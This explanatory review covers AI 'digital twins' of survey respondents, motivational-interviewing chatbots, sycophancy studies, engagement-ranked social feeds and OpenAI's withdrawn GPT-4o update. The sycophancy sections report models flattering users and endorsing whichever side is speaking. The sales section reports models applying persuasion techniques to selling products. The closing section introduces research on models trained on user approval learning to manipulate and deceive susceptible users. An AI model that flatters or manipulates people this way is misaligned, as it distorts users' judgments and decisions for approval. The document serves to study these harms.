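Ahn and colleagues show how the same twins can score well on one measure and badly on another. They divide each answer into parts. In the invented example below, Ruth answers three questions on a scale of 0 to 100, once in spring and once in summer.

| | I want to stop smoking | I avoid places where people smoke | I worry about my health |
|---|---|---|---|
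| Average answer of all respondents | 60 | 50 | 65 |
| Ruth's general tendency to give high answers | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| What is particular to Ruth on this question | +20 | −25 | +5 |
| Noise in spring | −5 | +5 | +10 |
| Her answer in spring | 80 | 35 | 85 |
| Noise in summer | +5 | −10 | 0 |
| Her answer in summer | 90 | 20 | 75 |

The second and third rows together are Ruth's stable signal. A forecaster who knows nothing about her and gives the average answer to each question is off by 20, 15 and 20 points in spring, an accuracy of 82%.

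The same thing happens with real data. Ahn and colleagues recalculated the accuracy of Toubia and colleagues' twins. The twins scored 72.7%, which is 89% of the human ceiling of 81.6%, the score people got when reproducing their own answers. But predicting the average answer for everyone scored 75.6%, or 93% of the ceiling. The average also beat the language model in the three other datasets they examined, by one to two points.

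This baseline has the advantage of using other people's answers to the same question, which a company asking a new question would not have. It is still the right check on a claim about individuals, because it shows how well a forecaster can score while knowing nothing about the person. Researchers have rarely made this check. Ahn and colleagues found 52 empirical papers that favoured using models in place of people, and 35 of them tested only averages. Six compared predictions with each person's answers across several questions, but none of them reported how well the average alone would have done.

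A twin with some information about Ruth can predict her less accurately than a forecaster with none, partly because the model's estimate of the average is off, by about nine points out of 100 in the 19 new studies. The twins' answers also stray too far from the average. When a forecaster's answers correlate with people's at about 0.2, its squared error is lowest if those answers spread a fifth as widely as people's. The twins' answers typically spread about 60% as widely. That is less than real people's answers vary, as Peng and colleagues complained, but still far more than such a weak correlation justifies.

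To avoid crediting the model for predicting the average answer, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer from both the person's answer and the prediction, then measured how much of the remaining variation the model explained. In Toubia and colleagues' dataset, 2,057 people each answered some of 49 suitable questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. The repeated answers made it possible to separate signal from noise.

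| Part of people's deviation from the average | Share of the deviation | Recovered from the person's earlier answers | Recovered by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, and the same on every question | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Stable, but particular to one question | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

The two stable parts add up to 61.2%, the most that any forecaster could explain. The language model explained 5.28%, about 9% of that maximum. It was given the rest of each person's record but not their earlier answers to these questions. Those earlier answers, although also noisy, explained far more.

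The small amount that the model explained was not due to chance. The amount was 4.44% in the 19 new studies, and when the researchers paired each twin's answers with a different participant from the same study, it fell to almost nothing in all 10,000 reshufflings. The twins therefore contain some information about the particular people they simulate, but too little to replace them.

### Lasting particularity

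The division in the table applies directly to behaviour that looks contradictory. Ruth wants to stop smoking more than most people do, yet she avoids smoky places less than most. Both deviations appear again in summer, so they are part of what is stable about her. Someone who thought of her as a "health-conscious person" or a "committed smoker" would find one of the two answers out of character, and might put it down to carelessness.

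Across the 2,057 people, the part of the deviation specific to one question was about eight and a half times as large as the general part. An observer who averages a person's answers, or discards whatever doesn't fit the general picture, would therefore lose most of the stable information. Mischel and Shoda had found something similar in the "if this, then that" patterns of children at a summer camp.

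This doesn't make every particularity a contradiction. Ahn and colleagues give the example of somebody who likes jazz and dislikes cilantro, which involves no conflict. The division also doesn't show why a pattern lasts. Ruth's low answer about smoky places could reflect a divided mind, or simply friends who smoke. But it does rule out erratic answering as the explanation for most of the deviation in these data. The evidence comes from surveys and survey experiments over a few weeks, so it doesn't establish how much of a person's everyday conduct is equally stable.

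### Longer records and further training

Ahn and colleagues tested whether giving twins more information about a person improves their predictions, using GPT-4.1 throughout on the 19 new studies. The model explained 0.10% of the deviation with no information about the person, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record. The improvement is large in relative terms, but nearly all of the stable signal remains unexplained. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models did no better with the full record, and instructing the model to reason step by step did not help. Short personal descriptions had added almost nothing in Psych-201.

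Much of the difficulty seems to be whether the record is relevant to the question. On ten questions about support for public policies, the model recovered 13.4 points of the deviation as question-specific signal. On 29 questions of other kinds, it recovered only 0.4 points, although people's answers contained about as much of this signal. A record that includes Ruth's politics can help a good deal in predicting whether she supports a tobacco tax, but her scores on 19 personality tests may be little help in predicting what she does on Fridays with particular friends.

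The records might also contain clues that the language model fails to use. To check, Ahn and colleagues used *ridge regression*, a standard statistical method that predicts an answer from a weighted sum of the facts in the record and keeps the weights small, so that chance patterns count for less. For each question, they fitted the weights on some participants' data and used them to predict other participants' answers. The next table compares these predictions with the language model's.

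| | New studies | Repeated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the full record | 4.44% | 5.28% |
| Ridge regression on the same records | 9.00% | 15.35% |
| Most that any forecaster could explain | about 61% (assumed) | 61.2% |

The regression found two to three times as much signal as the language model in the same records. This shows that the records contain more than the model extracted, but not that the model reasons badly, because the regression could also learn from other people's answers to the question it was predicting. In the last row, even the regression explained only a quarter of the possible amount on the repeated questions, so most of the stable signal was either missing from the records or present in a form that a weighted sum can't capture.

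Peng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with XGBoost, a more flexible method that combines many small decision trees. Even after it had trained on 650 people's answers to the target question, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given nobody's answers to the new questions, ranked people about as well as XGBoost did after training on 180 participants, but were only as accurate as XGBoost trained on about 75. Twins could therefore help a researcher who wants a rough idea of who will respond more strongly and has no budget to survey 180 people.

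Further training on human answers made the twins worse at telling people apart. The question-specific signal that the model recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 points in the 19 new studies, and from 5.67 to 0.52 in the repeated questions. Yet in the new studies the spread of the twins' answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, so a company that checked only the distribution of answers would have concluded that its twins had improved. The training had taught the model how much people vary, but not which people would differ in which direction.

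A model can also learn the answers to particular studies instead of how people differ. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.57% of the deviation in those experiments but only 0.73% in 40 experiments held out of its training. GPT-4o-mini without that training explained 1.77% in the same 40.

### Twins built with a newer model

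A 2026 revision of the interview study reports more favourable results. Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and built twins from demographics, interviews, survey answers, or interviews and survey answers together. They also checked for the distortions Peng and colleagues had described.

The twins built from demographics showed insufficient individuation. Among 200 participants, they matched a generic model given no information about the person 75% of the time, and matched the person 61% of the time. Twins built from both an interview and survey answers matched the generic model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time, while participants matched their own answers 80% of the time. These richer twins also matched the person slightly more often than they matched the demographic stereotype. On personality questions, their error was 0.47 on a five-point scale, compared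 with 0.65 for a forecast that gives everybody the average score.

Insufficient individuation is therefore not built into language models. The results may differ from the earlier ones because the model was stronger, but the questions were also much closer to the records. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The twins built from survey answers were given the person's answers to other questions in the same survey. Relevance should help most under these conditions, as it did with the policy questions. Running the newer model on the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues would show how much of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar subjects.

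Training also worked better here than in the 19 studies. An open model that the researchers trained on the participants' own answers, along with their interviews and surveys, came close to the Opus twins on personality and had smaller distortions. It had trained on the tasks it was later tested on, whereas the trained twins in those studies faced new ones. Three of the researchers, including Park, founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour after they had designed the study and collected the data.

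### People with tidy opinions

A twin may also miss contradictions because it makes a person's opinions fit together too well. Political scientists use *constraint* to mean how well a person's opinion on one subject predicts their opinions on others. In a highly constrained population, a woman's view on gun control would predict her views on abortion, taxes and immigration, but real people are much less predictable.

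*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, February 2026) used 28 models and 52 attitudes to test whether simulated respondents hold more orderly beliefs than real ones. Using Claude Opus 5.5, the revised study by Park and colleagues measures the direction and size of this kind of distortion among its own participants.

| | Real people | Twins from demographics | Twins from interviews and surveys |
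|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two attitudes | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Variation that a single dimension can account for | 14% | 43% | 24% |
| Average correlation between an attitude and political ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

By every measure, the simulated people were more consistent than real people. Among twins built from demographics, one attitude predicted another three times as strongly as it did among real people. A poll of these twins would show a public divided into much neater camps than the real one. Adding interviews and survey answers removed about 60% of the excess consistency.

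Some of the gap reflects noise in people's answers, which weakens the correlations between them. If the survey answers were as noisy as those that Ahn and colleagues analysed, the correlation between people's stable attitudes would be about 0.20 instead of 0.12. That is close to the figure for the richer twins, which may therefore be about as consistent as people's stable attitudes. But it is still far below 0.36, so twins given only a few facts about a person do add consistency that the person lacks.

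Such a twin of Ruth would probably predict from her wish to quit smoking that she also avoids smoky bars, resents tobacco companies and welcomes reminders. Each guess is sensible on its own, but together they describe someone with no inner conflict.

### What people say and what they do

Nearly all of this evidence concerns answers to questions. Park and colleagues also tested whether their participants would share, trust and cooperate by having them play five short games for real money. In one, a player decides how much of a sum to give away. The revised study measured how far the twin's choice was from the person's on a scale from 0 to 1.

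| Forecaster | Average error |
|---|---|
| The person, two weeks later | 0.21 |
| Twins from demographics | 0.27 |
| The average choice, for everybody | 0.28 |
| Twins from interviews | 0.28 |
| Twins from interviews and surveys | 0.29 |
| Random choice | 0.39 |

The two-hour interview did not improve predictions of these choices, although it had greatly improved predictions of survey answers. Twins with interviews and surveys ranked people less accurately than twins with demographics alone. Both kinds of twin were equally biased towards the choice that would earn the most money, and this was the only one of eight distortions that better records did not reduce. After further training, the model made the opposite error by contributing too much to others, and it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

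Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves and what they value, but not how this turns into action when money or reputation is at stake. A twin built from Ruth's own account would reflect her intention to stop, but not whether she does. The researchers propose adding records of what people do, which for Ruth would include her receipts. They cite work in which a model predicted people's later behaviour from their everyday computer use, recorded with their consent.

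## Conversations with people who are undecided

Even a perfect forecast that Ruth will smoke on Friday doesn't determine what her app should say to her at half past five. Counsellors faced this problem long before software developers did, and researchers who build chatbots for undecided people have borrowed two ideas from counselling, the stages-of-change model and motivational interviewing.

### Stages of change and motivational interviewing

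The *stages-of-change model* divides a change of habit into five stages. The definitions below follow *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (Bak, Quan and colleagues, 2025), and the messages are invented.

| Stage | The person | What a smoker might write |
|---|---|---|
| Precontemplation | Sees no problem and resists change | "I only smoke at weekends, so it's fine." |
| Contemplation | Sees the problem and weighs the pros and cons, often with ambivalence | "I should stop, but I'd miss it." |
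| Preparation | Intends to start within a month and takes first steps | "I've bought patches for the first of the month." |
| Action | Changed within the past six months | "Three weeks without one." |
| Maintenance | Has kept up the change for more than six months | "It's been a year, but weddings are hard." |

Under this model, help should match the person's stage. A person in contemplation has little use for a quitting schedule until she has worked out how smoking fits with the rest of what she values. Ruth is mostly in that stage, but on a Tuesday she may sound as if she is preparing to quit, and a chatbot that recorded her stage then could be using the wrong one by Friday.

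*Motivational interviewing* aims to help people explore and resolve their ambivalence. As Shenoi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, the counsellor first builds trust, then agrees on a direction with the client, draws out the client's own reasons for change, and finally helps the client plan. Throughout, the counsellor listens for *change talk*, which is anything the client says in favour of changing ("I hate the smell on my coat"), and *sustain talk*, which favours carrying on as before ("Friday is the only time I see everyone"). She asks about change talk and repeats it back. When she hears sustain talk, she gently returns to the gap between what the client does and what the client wants, without arguing.

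Pushing tends to fail because an ambivalent person already knows both sides of the argument. If the app argues for stopping, Ruth naturally responds with her reasons for smoking. According to the theory, saying those reasons aloud makes her more attached to them. She may also be defending her right to decide for herself. *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople* (Kong and Moon, 2025) includes some questions from a knowledge test for practitioners. One question is what clients often do when a therapist argues that they need to change, and the expected answer is that they argue against changing.

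Shenoi and colleagues cite evidence that motivational interviewing works for exercise, smoking and alcohol. It is harder to show that change talk is the reason. People who talk more about changing may have been readier to change before the conversation began, so change talk is a proxy for progress.

Suppose Ruth types, "I do want to stop, but tonight's the only time I see everyone." A poor reply would be: "Smoking causes cancer and heart disease. Tell your friends you've quit, chew gum, and leave early if you're tempted." The facts are right, but she didn't ask for them, and her easiest response is to explain why she can't leave early.

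A better reply would be: "You'd hate to lose Fridays with your friends, and you've also gone four days without a cigarette. What would you like tonight to be like?" This restates both sides of Ruth's ambivalence, credits her for the four days, and lets her decide what to do next. Counsellors call such a restatement a *reflection*. A simple reflection repeats what the client said, while a complex one adds something she only implied, such as "It's the company you'd miss, more than the cigarette." A complex reflection may be wrong, but Ruth can then correct it.

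### General chatbots in 2024

Michelle Bak and Jessie Chin published an early test of whether general chatbots adapt to these stages. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's summary, *Large language models can't effectively recognize users' motivation*, they wrote 25 scenarios covering all five stages and problems such as inactivity, poor diet and substance dependency. They then assessed how ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Llama 2 responded to the scenarios, without involving real users.

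The chatbots gave relevant information to people who had goals and were committed to acting. They failed to recognise people who were hesitant or resistant, and didn't give them information that might have moved them towards change. Someone who resists exercise, for example, is more likely to respond to an explanation of how inactivity is harming them than to details of a gym. Even when people were already changing their habits, the chatbots suggested finding support from others but not using rewards or removing triggers. They would have told Ruth to ring her sister, but not to avoid the shop on the way to the bar.

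Chin attributes this to people wording their questions in much the same way at every stage. If so, nobody could identify the stage from a single message, and the right reply would be a question. But she also says the models missed the difference when a person said outright that they were thinking about a change and weren't ready to act, which is a clearer failure.

All three chatbots are long out of date. Newer models do very well on written stories about conflicting desires, so they would probably recognise more of Bak and Chin's hesitant people. They might not respond any better, though, since the models that Gu and colleagues tested often identified what a character knew but then failed to use that information.

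### Chatbots built to counsel

Developers have since tried to teach language models the counselling style directly. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, had GPT-4 rewrite 2,000 Chinese counselling conversations in the style of motivational interviewing, then trained three small open models on the results. Shenoi and colleagues built a program called Aimi around an unmodified Llama 3.3. For each message, Aimi checks how far the conversation has progressed and whether the person has gone off topic, plans a reply using techniques suited to that point, then writes it. Bak and colleagues made *CounselLLM* by giving an open model a counsellor's role to play and examples from earlier counselling sessions. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes adding a language model to a scripted nutrition chatbot.

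| System | Who talked to it | Who judged, and on what | What people did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | Two researchers playing invented clients, in 30 conversations | Two graduate students, with a standard manual of overall ratings and counts of techniques | No real clients |
| Aimi | 18 adults playing inactive people | One expert, with a standard code for what each side says; participants also filled in a questionnaire | Not measured |
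| CounselLLM | People ambivalent about their diet | Participants, who reported their intentions, perceptions and knowledge | Not among the outcomes |
| Nutrition chatbot | 81 people over seven weeks | Measures of diet, emotional well-being and engagement | No consistent benefit |

Aimi did well on technique. Each participant also talked to a human coach and a scripted agent, for about 20 minutes each. The table shows the median scores.

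| | Aimi | Human coach | Scripted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Share of reflections that were complex | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Share of change talk in what participants said for or against change | 91% | 73% | 67% |

The human coach was a novice from the research group who had taken a ten-hour online course and a two-day refresher. The participants had little reluctance of their own to overcome, because 12 of the 18 already met the guideline for physical activity. The last row is especially hard to interpret. Participants could answer the scripted agent only by choosing from fixed options, so the people who wrote the script had largely decided how much change talk participants could produce. With the other two coaches, participants were pretending to be reluctant and could stop whenever they liked.

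Participants' own ratings, including how motivated they felt, did not differ significantly between the three, although with 18 people only a large difference would have been detectable. Some found Aimi long-winded and thought it used too many reflections, even though a high ratio of reflections to questions is a sign of skill in the coding system.

The Chinese models came close to real counselling sessions on the students' overall ratings of empathy, partnership and the handling of change talk and sustain talk. But they used fewer complex reflections and asked more questions for each reflection. The comparison was rough because the researchers had to translate the real sessions from English. In practice coding, the two students' overall ratings correlated at 0.84 with each other but only at about 0.65 with the reference scores, so the students may have made some of the same mistakes. The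 clients were also easier to help than Ruth would be. Each had a defined reason for the bad habit, and the researcher playing the client was to become motivated only if the chatbot addressed that reason. A real client may have several reasons, or not know what they are.

Of these three systems, people talked only to CounselLLM about a change they were really undecided about. After talking to it, they had stronger intentions to change their diet immediately, but their knowledge and perceptions stayed the same. Their intentions may have strengthened partly because they had spent time thinking about food or wanted to please a supportive counsellor.

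A sample exchange in the paper also shows how easy it is to confuse ambivalence with a practical obstacle. A client who grabs sugary cereal in the morning wants to eat better but struggles to find time and recipes. The counsellor praises the client's self-awareness and asks what small step would make healthy food easier to reach. This is a sensible reply to someone who has decided to change and faces an obstacle, but it would suit Ruth less well because part of her doesn't want to take the step.

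### After the conversation

The nutrition trial is the most informative of the four about everyday use, because it followed people for weeks. The researchers added two features to the chatbot. One used a language model to vary the wording of its scripted messages, and the other used a specially trained model to give nutritional counselling. Both did well when the researchers evaluated their output. The researchers then randomly assigned people to versions with and without the features, and found no consistent benefit for diet, well-being or engagement. With 81 people divided among several versions, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it did not find the clear benefit that the earlier evaluations might have suggested.

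Expert ratings could have the same weakness. They measure whether a counsellor followed the method, so a session can get top marks even if the client buys cigarettes straight afterwards. Scripted cases leave out the days between conversations, when a real client might have friends waiting at the bar or stop opening the app because she is embarrassed about last week.

Short trials usually measure people soon after the encouragement, when intentions are likely to be strongest. Even then, people often fail to act on them, as the exercise studies showed. Ruth's intention is already firm on Tuesdays, so a chatbot that strengthened it then might not change what she does on Friday at all. Seven weeks is also too short to observe the last stage of change, which by definition begins after six months.

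A trial could settle whether a counselling chatbot helps undecided smokers quit. It would randomly assign several hundred of them to a counselling chatbot, a chatbot that only gives information, or neither. It would count everyone who dropped out, and use breath tests to check who was still smoking after six months and after a year.

### Who chooses the direction

A counsellor who reinforces change talk takes one side of the client's ambivalence. This is easy to accept when the client came for help with quitting, but the same techniques could draw out Ruth's reasons for buying a packet. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, the founders of motivational interviewing, wrote in 2016 that it was unethical to use the method to sell products or to get people to do things that benefit the provider. They were responding to a diamond company that had advertised for a motivational interviewer to help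 it sell more.

Kong and Moon tested whether language models follow this rule. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two small Llama models to apply motivational interviewing to the sale of ten products, with three wordings for each, and labelled the 150 replies by hand. Five products were harmful, such as cigarettes and alcohol, and five were ordinary, such as diamonds and phones. The models refused 62 of the 75 requests about harmful products but complied with all 75 about ordinary ones, mostly without a warning.

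The researchers then showed the replies to the models and asked whether each was ethical. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 56%, while answering "unethical" every time would have scored 59%. Knowing more about motivational interviewing didn't help. GPT-4o got 95% on the practitioners' knowledge test but 43% on judging ethics, while GPT-3.5 had the lowest knowledge score and the highest ethics score. When the researchers told the models to think first about the purpose and ethical use of motivational interviewing, GPT-4o's accuracy on the ethics task rose to 81%, but that of one Llama model fell to 16%.

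These scores partly measure whether the models applied a professional rule that the question did not mention. Many people would see nothing wrong with a shop assistant who listens carefully to a customer and then sells her a phone. A bare refusal, which the researchers labelled ethical, also gives a model very little to judge. The results for ordinary products are still a reason for caution, because a company could describe almost anything it sells to Ruth as ordinary, including a subscription to the app. All five models are now old. No customers took part, so the study can't show how persuasive the sales talk would have been.

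### Agreeing with whoever is speaking

A chatbot can also mishandle ambivalence by agreeing too readily. Excessive agreement or flattery is called *sycophancy*, and it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. It is hard to measure in personal matters because a model's approval of what someone did may just reflect different moral standards from those of the person checking it.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge both sides of a conflict by the same standards. It used 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, all by writers the forum had cleared. GPT-4o retold each story from the other person's side. Eleven models then read the two versions separately and could answer only that the writer was or wasn't at fault. A model with consistent standards, whatever they were, should not clear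 both parties, but on average the models did so in 48% of the conflicts.

Some of this could be general leniency. A model that cleared 69% of writers at random would clear both sides in about 48% of pairs. Telling the same stories in the third person would help separate leniency from a bias toward the user. The effect on someone seeking advice is similar in either case, since she hears that she did nothing wrong whichever side she was on.

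Newer models still do this, and the rate depends on how people reach them. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran the test on 1,000 pairs with ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tested each model through its consumer website and through the programming interface that developers and most researchers use. ChatGPT cleared both sides 24.2 percentage points more often on the website, while DeepSeek did so less often there (43.0%) than through the programming interface (82.3%). The companies add their own instructions and other features to the websites, but Klem and Peters could not identify which of these made the difference. Results from a programming interface may therefore be a poor guide to the product that Ruth uses, and a company can change that product at any time.

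### Effects on the person who is agreed with

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how agreement affects people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. All participants then rated how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how the group that received agreement differed from the other group, on scales from 1 to 7.

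| | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone of the reply nor the label significantly affected these two ratings. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

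The effect on willingness to repair was much smaller for people's own conflicts, at half a point, though that is still a lot for one short chat. The experiments had no neutral condition; the researchers had found that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite. The researchers also measured intentions right after the chat, so the results don't show how many people went on to mend the relationship, or would have done so anyway after a night's sleep.

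Participants rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the agreeing chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the chatbot that left participants less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues found in *ELEPHANT* that the human preference datasets used in post-training also reward such replies.

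### How agreement can settle ambivalence

These experiments concern disputes between two people, but Ruth has a similar dispute with herself. On Tuesday she might ask a chatbot whether she is right to skip the bar this week. On Friday, just before she passes the shop, she might ask whether her sister is being unreasonable about one cigarette. A chatbot that endorses whoever is asking will say yes both times. Each answer repeats one side of her own argument as though it were an outside opinion.

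In the experiments, agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. In Ruth's case, the neglected point of view is the one she holds on other days. She may stop feeling torn without having weighed anything. A system that contributed to this will have reinforced her "sustain talk", as it is called in motivational interviewing, but will detect only that she is satisfied.

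This is an inference from a different kind of conflict, and it could be tested. Researchers could ask undecided people to rate their reasons for and against a habit separately, have them talk to a chatbot that either agrees with them or counsels them, and repeat the ratings afterwards and a week later. If agreement settles ambivalence, ratings for the side the person didn't voice should fall. If those ratings held steady, there would be much less reason to worry.

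Any such test would need a better definition of sycophancy than those in use. Two other measures in *ELEPHANT* count how often a reply validates the user's feelings and how often it avoids clear guidance. On general requests for advice, models validated people in 72% of replies and human advisers in 22%. The good reply to Ruth would probably count against a model on both measures, because it sympathises with her without telling her what to do. Unlike flattery, it takes account of her four smoke-free days when she is talking about Friday. Cheng and colleagues accept that validation and indirectness are sometimes appropriate, so the two-sided test is the more convincing measure.

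### Evaluating what a conversation does to the user

Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* that developers mostly test what a system can do and should also test how talking to it affects people. They propose judging whether a system reads the user's situation correctly, responds suitably to emotion, avoids claiming undeserved authority, leaves the user able to make their own decisions, and allows for differences between users, such as age. Before release, experts or other AI models would rate its replies to prepared scenarios. After release, questionnaires would track users' confidence and the quality of their decisions.

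The sycophancy experiments are good evidence for the general argument. Participants preferred the replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship, so measuring user satisfaction or checking for factual errors would not have revealed the problem. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites the experiments as direct support for treating sycophancy as a psychological and social safety concern rather than a technical alignment problem.

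The proposal is weaker on method. The paper is conceptual and has no data, and ratings of prepared scenarios are much like the evaluations in which the nutrition chatbot scored well before its trial. An AI judge might also have the same biases as the model it is judging. Economides and colleagues recognise that only data on users' behaviour and outcomes can validate such ratings, but they would still use the ratings when those data are unavailable, as they nearly always are before a product's release. Several of them run or advise companies in this field, although they declare no competing financial interests in the work.

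People may also disagree about which effects count as good. If Ruth talks to her app for a month and decides to keep her Friday cigarette, a health service might record a failure, while someone who cares mainly about her independence might record a success. An evaluator could avoid choosing between these judgments by asking whether she can still give the reasons on both sides and whether she stands by her decision the following Tuesday.

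## Observation of products trained on engagement or approval

The sycophancy experiments suggest that training a product on users' clicks or ratings could make it worse for those users while the company's metrics improve. To find out whether this happens, researchers study products already in use. They can record a feed's posts or a chatbot's replies, but they usually can't see how the company trained the system, so their conclusions about causes and motives are partly inference.

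### Twitter's two feeds

In 2023 Twitter, now X, ranked posts by predicting how a user would engage with them, for example by replying or by staying on a post for at least two minutes. Users could also choose a chronological feed of the newest posts from accounts they followed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared the two feeds. A user may see many angry posts because she follows angry people. The chronological feed already reflects her choice of accounts, so any extra anger in the ranked feed comes from the algorithm.

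The study ran for two weeks in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order. For each one, they judged the writer's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also said whether the writer was hostile to the other side and how they now felt about their political opponents.

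The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. If anger scores followed a bell curve, the 0.47 in the first row would mean that the average post in the ranked feed was angrier than about 68% of posts in the chronological feed.

| | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
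| Writer's hostility to political opponents | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study slightly preferred the ranked feed's posts overall, but they wanted its political posts less than those in the chronological feed. Reading the ranked posts made people a little happier as well as angrier. The study therefore shows that engagement conflicted with what users wanted from political posts, but not that ranking by engagement fails users in general.

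The comparison has several weaknesses. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and rating 20 posts one by one is more deliberate than scrolling. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts it has shown them. The changes in opinion may also fade. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

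The study also didn't record what its own participants clicked on. The evidence that people spend more time on the ranked feed comes from other users, so it can't show that the same person dislikes a post and engages with it anyway.

### Replies to disagreeable posts

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) also recorded engagement. In the autumn of 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts. Users' own values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted among those posts. The algorithm therefore tended to favour posts expressing values the user ranked low.

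The participants' behaviour suggests an explanation. They mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but according to code the company published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Suppose Ruth likes 20 posts by former smokers and then argues with a man who says that quitting is for the weak. Her one reply could outweigh the 20 likes, and the feed would show her more posts like his.

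Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), a summary of this research, says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The data don't support that for likes and reposts, which are far more common than replies. The evidence on replies is limited, because the researchers had value labels for 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and only about 65 of those would be replies at the overall rate. In a repeat of the study, the mismatch between values and ranking appeared among Democrats (−0.20) but not among Republicans (0.04).

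Epstein and colleagues say their explanation fits the data but has not yet been tested as a cause. A direct test would change how much replies count in the ranking for some users but not others. In a related experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched X's algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed, but that changes the whole ranking at once.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

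On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on user ratings, which should be a better guide than replies because a "thumbs up" at least expresses approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

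In post-training, OpenAI scores a model's replies on several things at once, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new score, combined with changes to the model's memory and training data, weakened the main score that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

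The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this "the wrong call". The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training had taught the model to win approval in ways that were bad for users, that would have shown up as an improvement in the ratings.

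OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

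These accounts are credible on the sequence of events, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. They are weaker on the cause. OpenAI published no figures and no comparison of the model with and without the new score, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The company wanted a model that users liked, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it wanted one that flattered them, but it relied on a measure that didn't distinguish the two.

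### Models that single out susceptible users

Researchers can control a model's training by doing it themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on approval from users simulated by language models.

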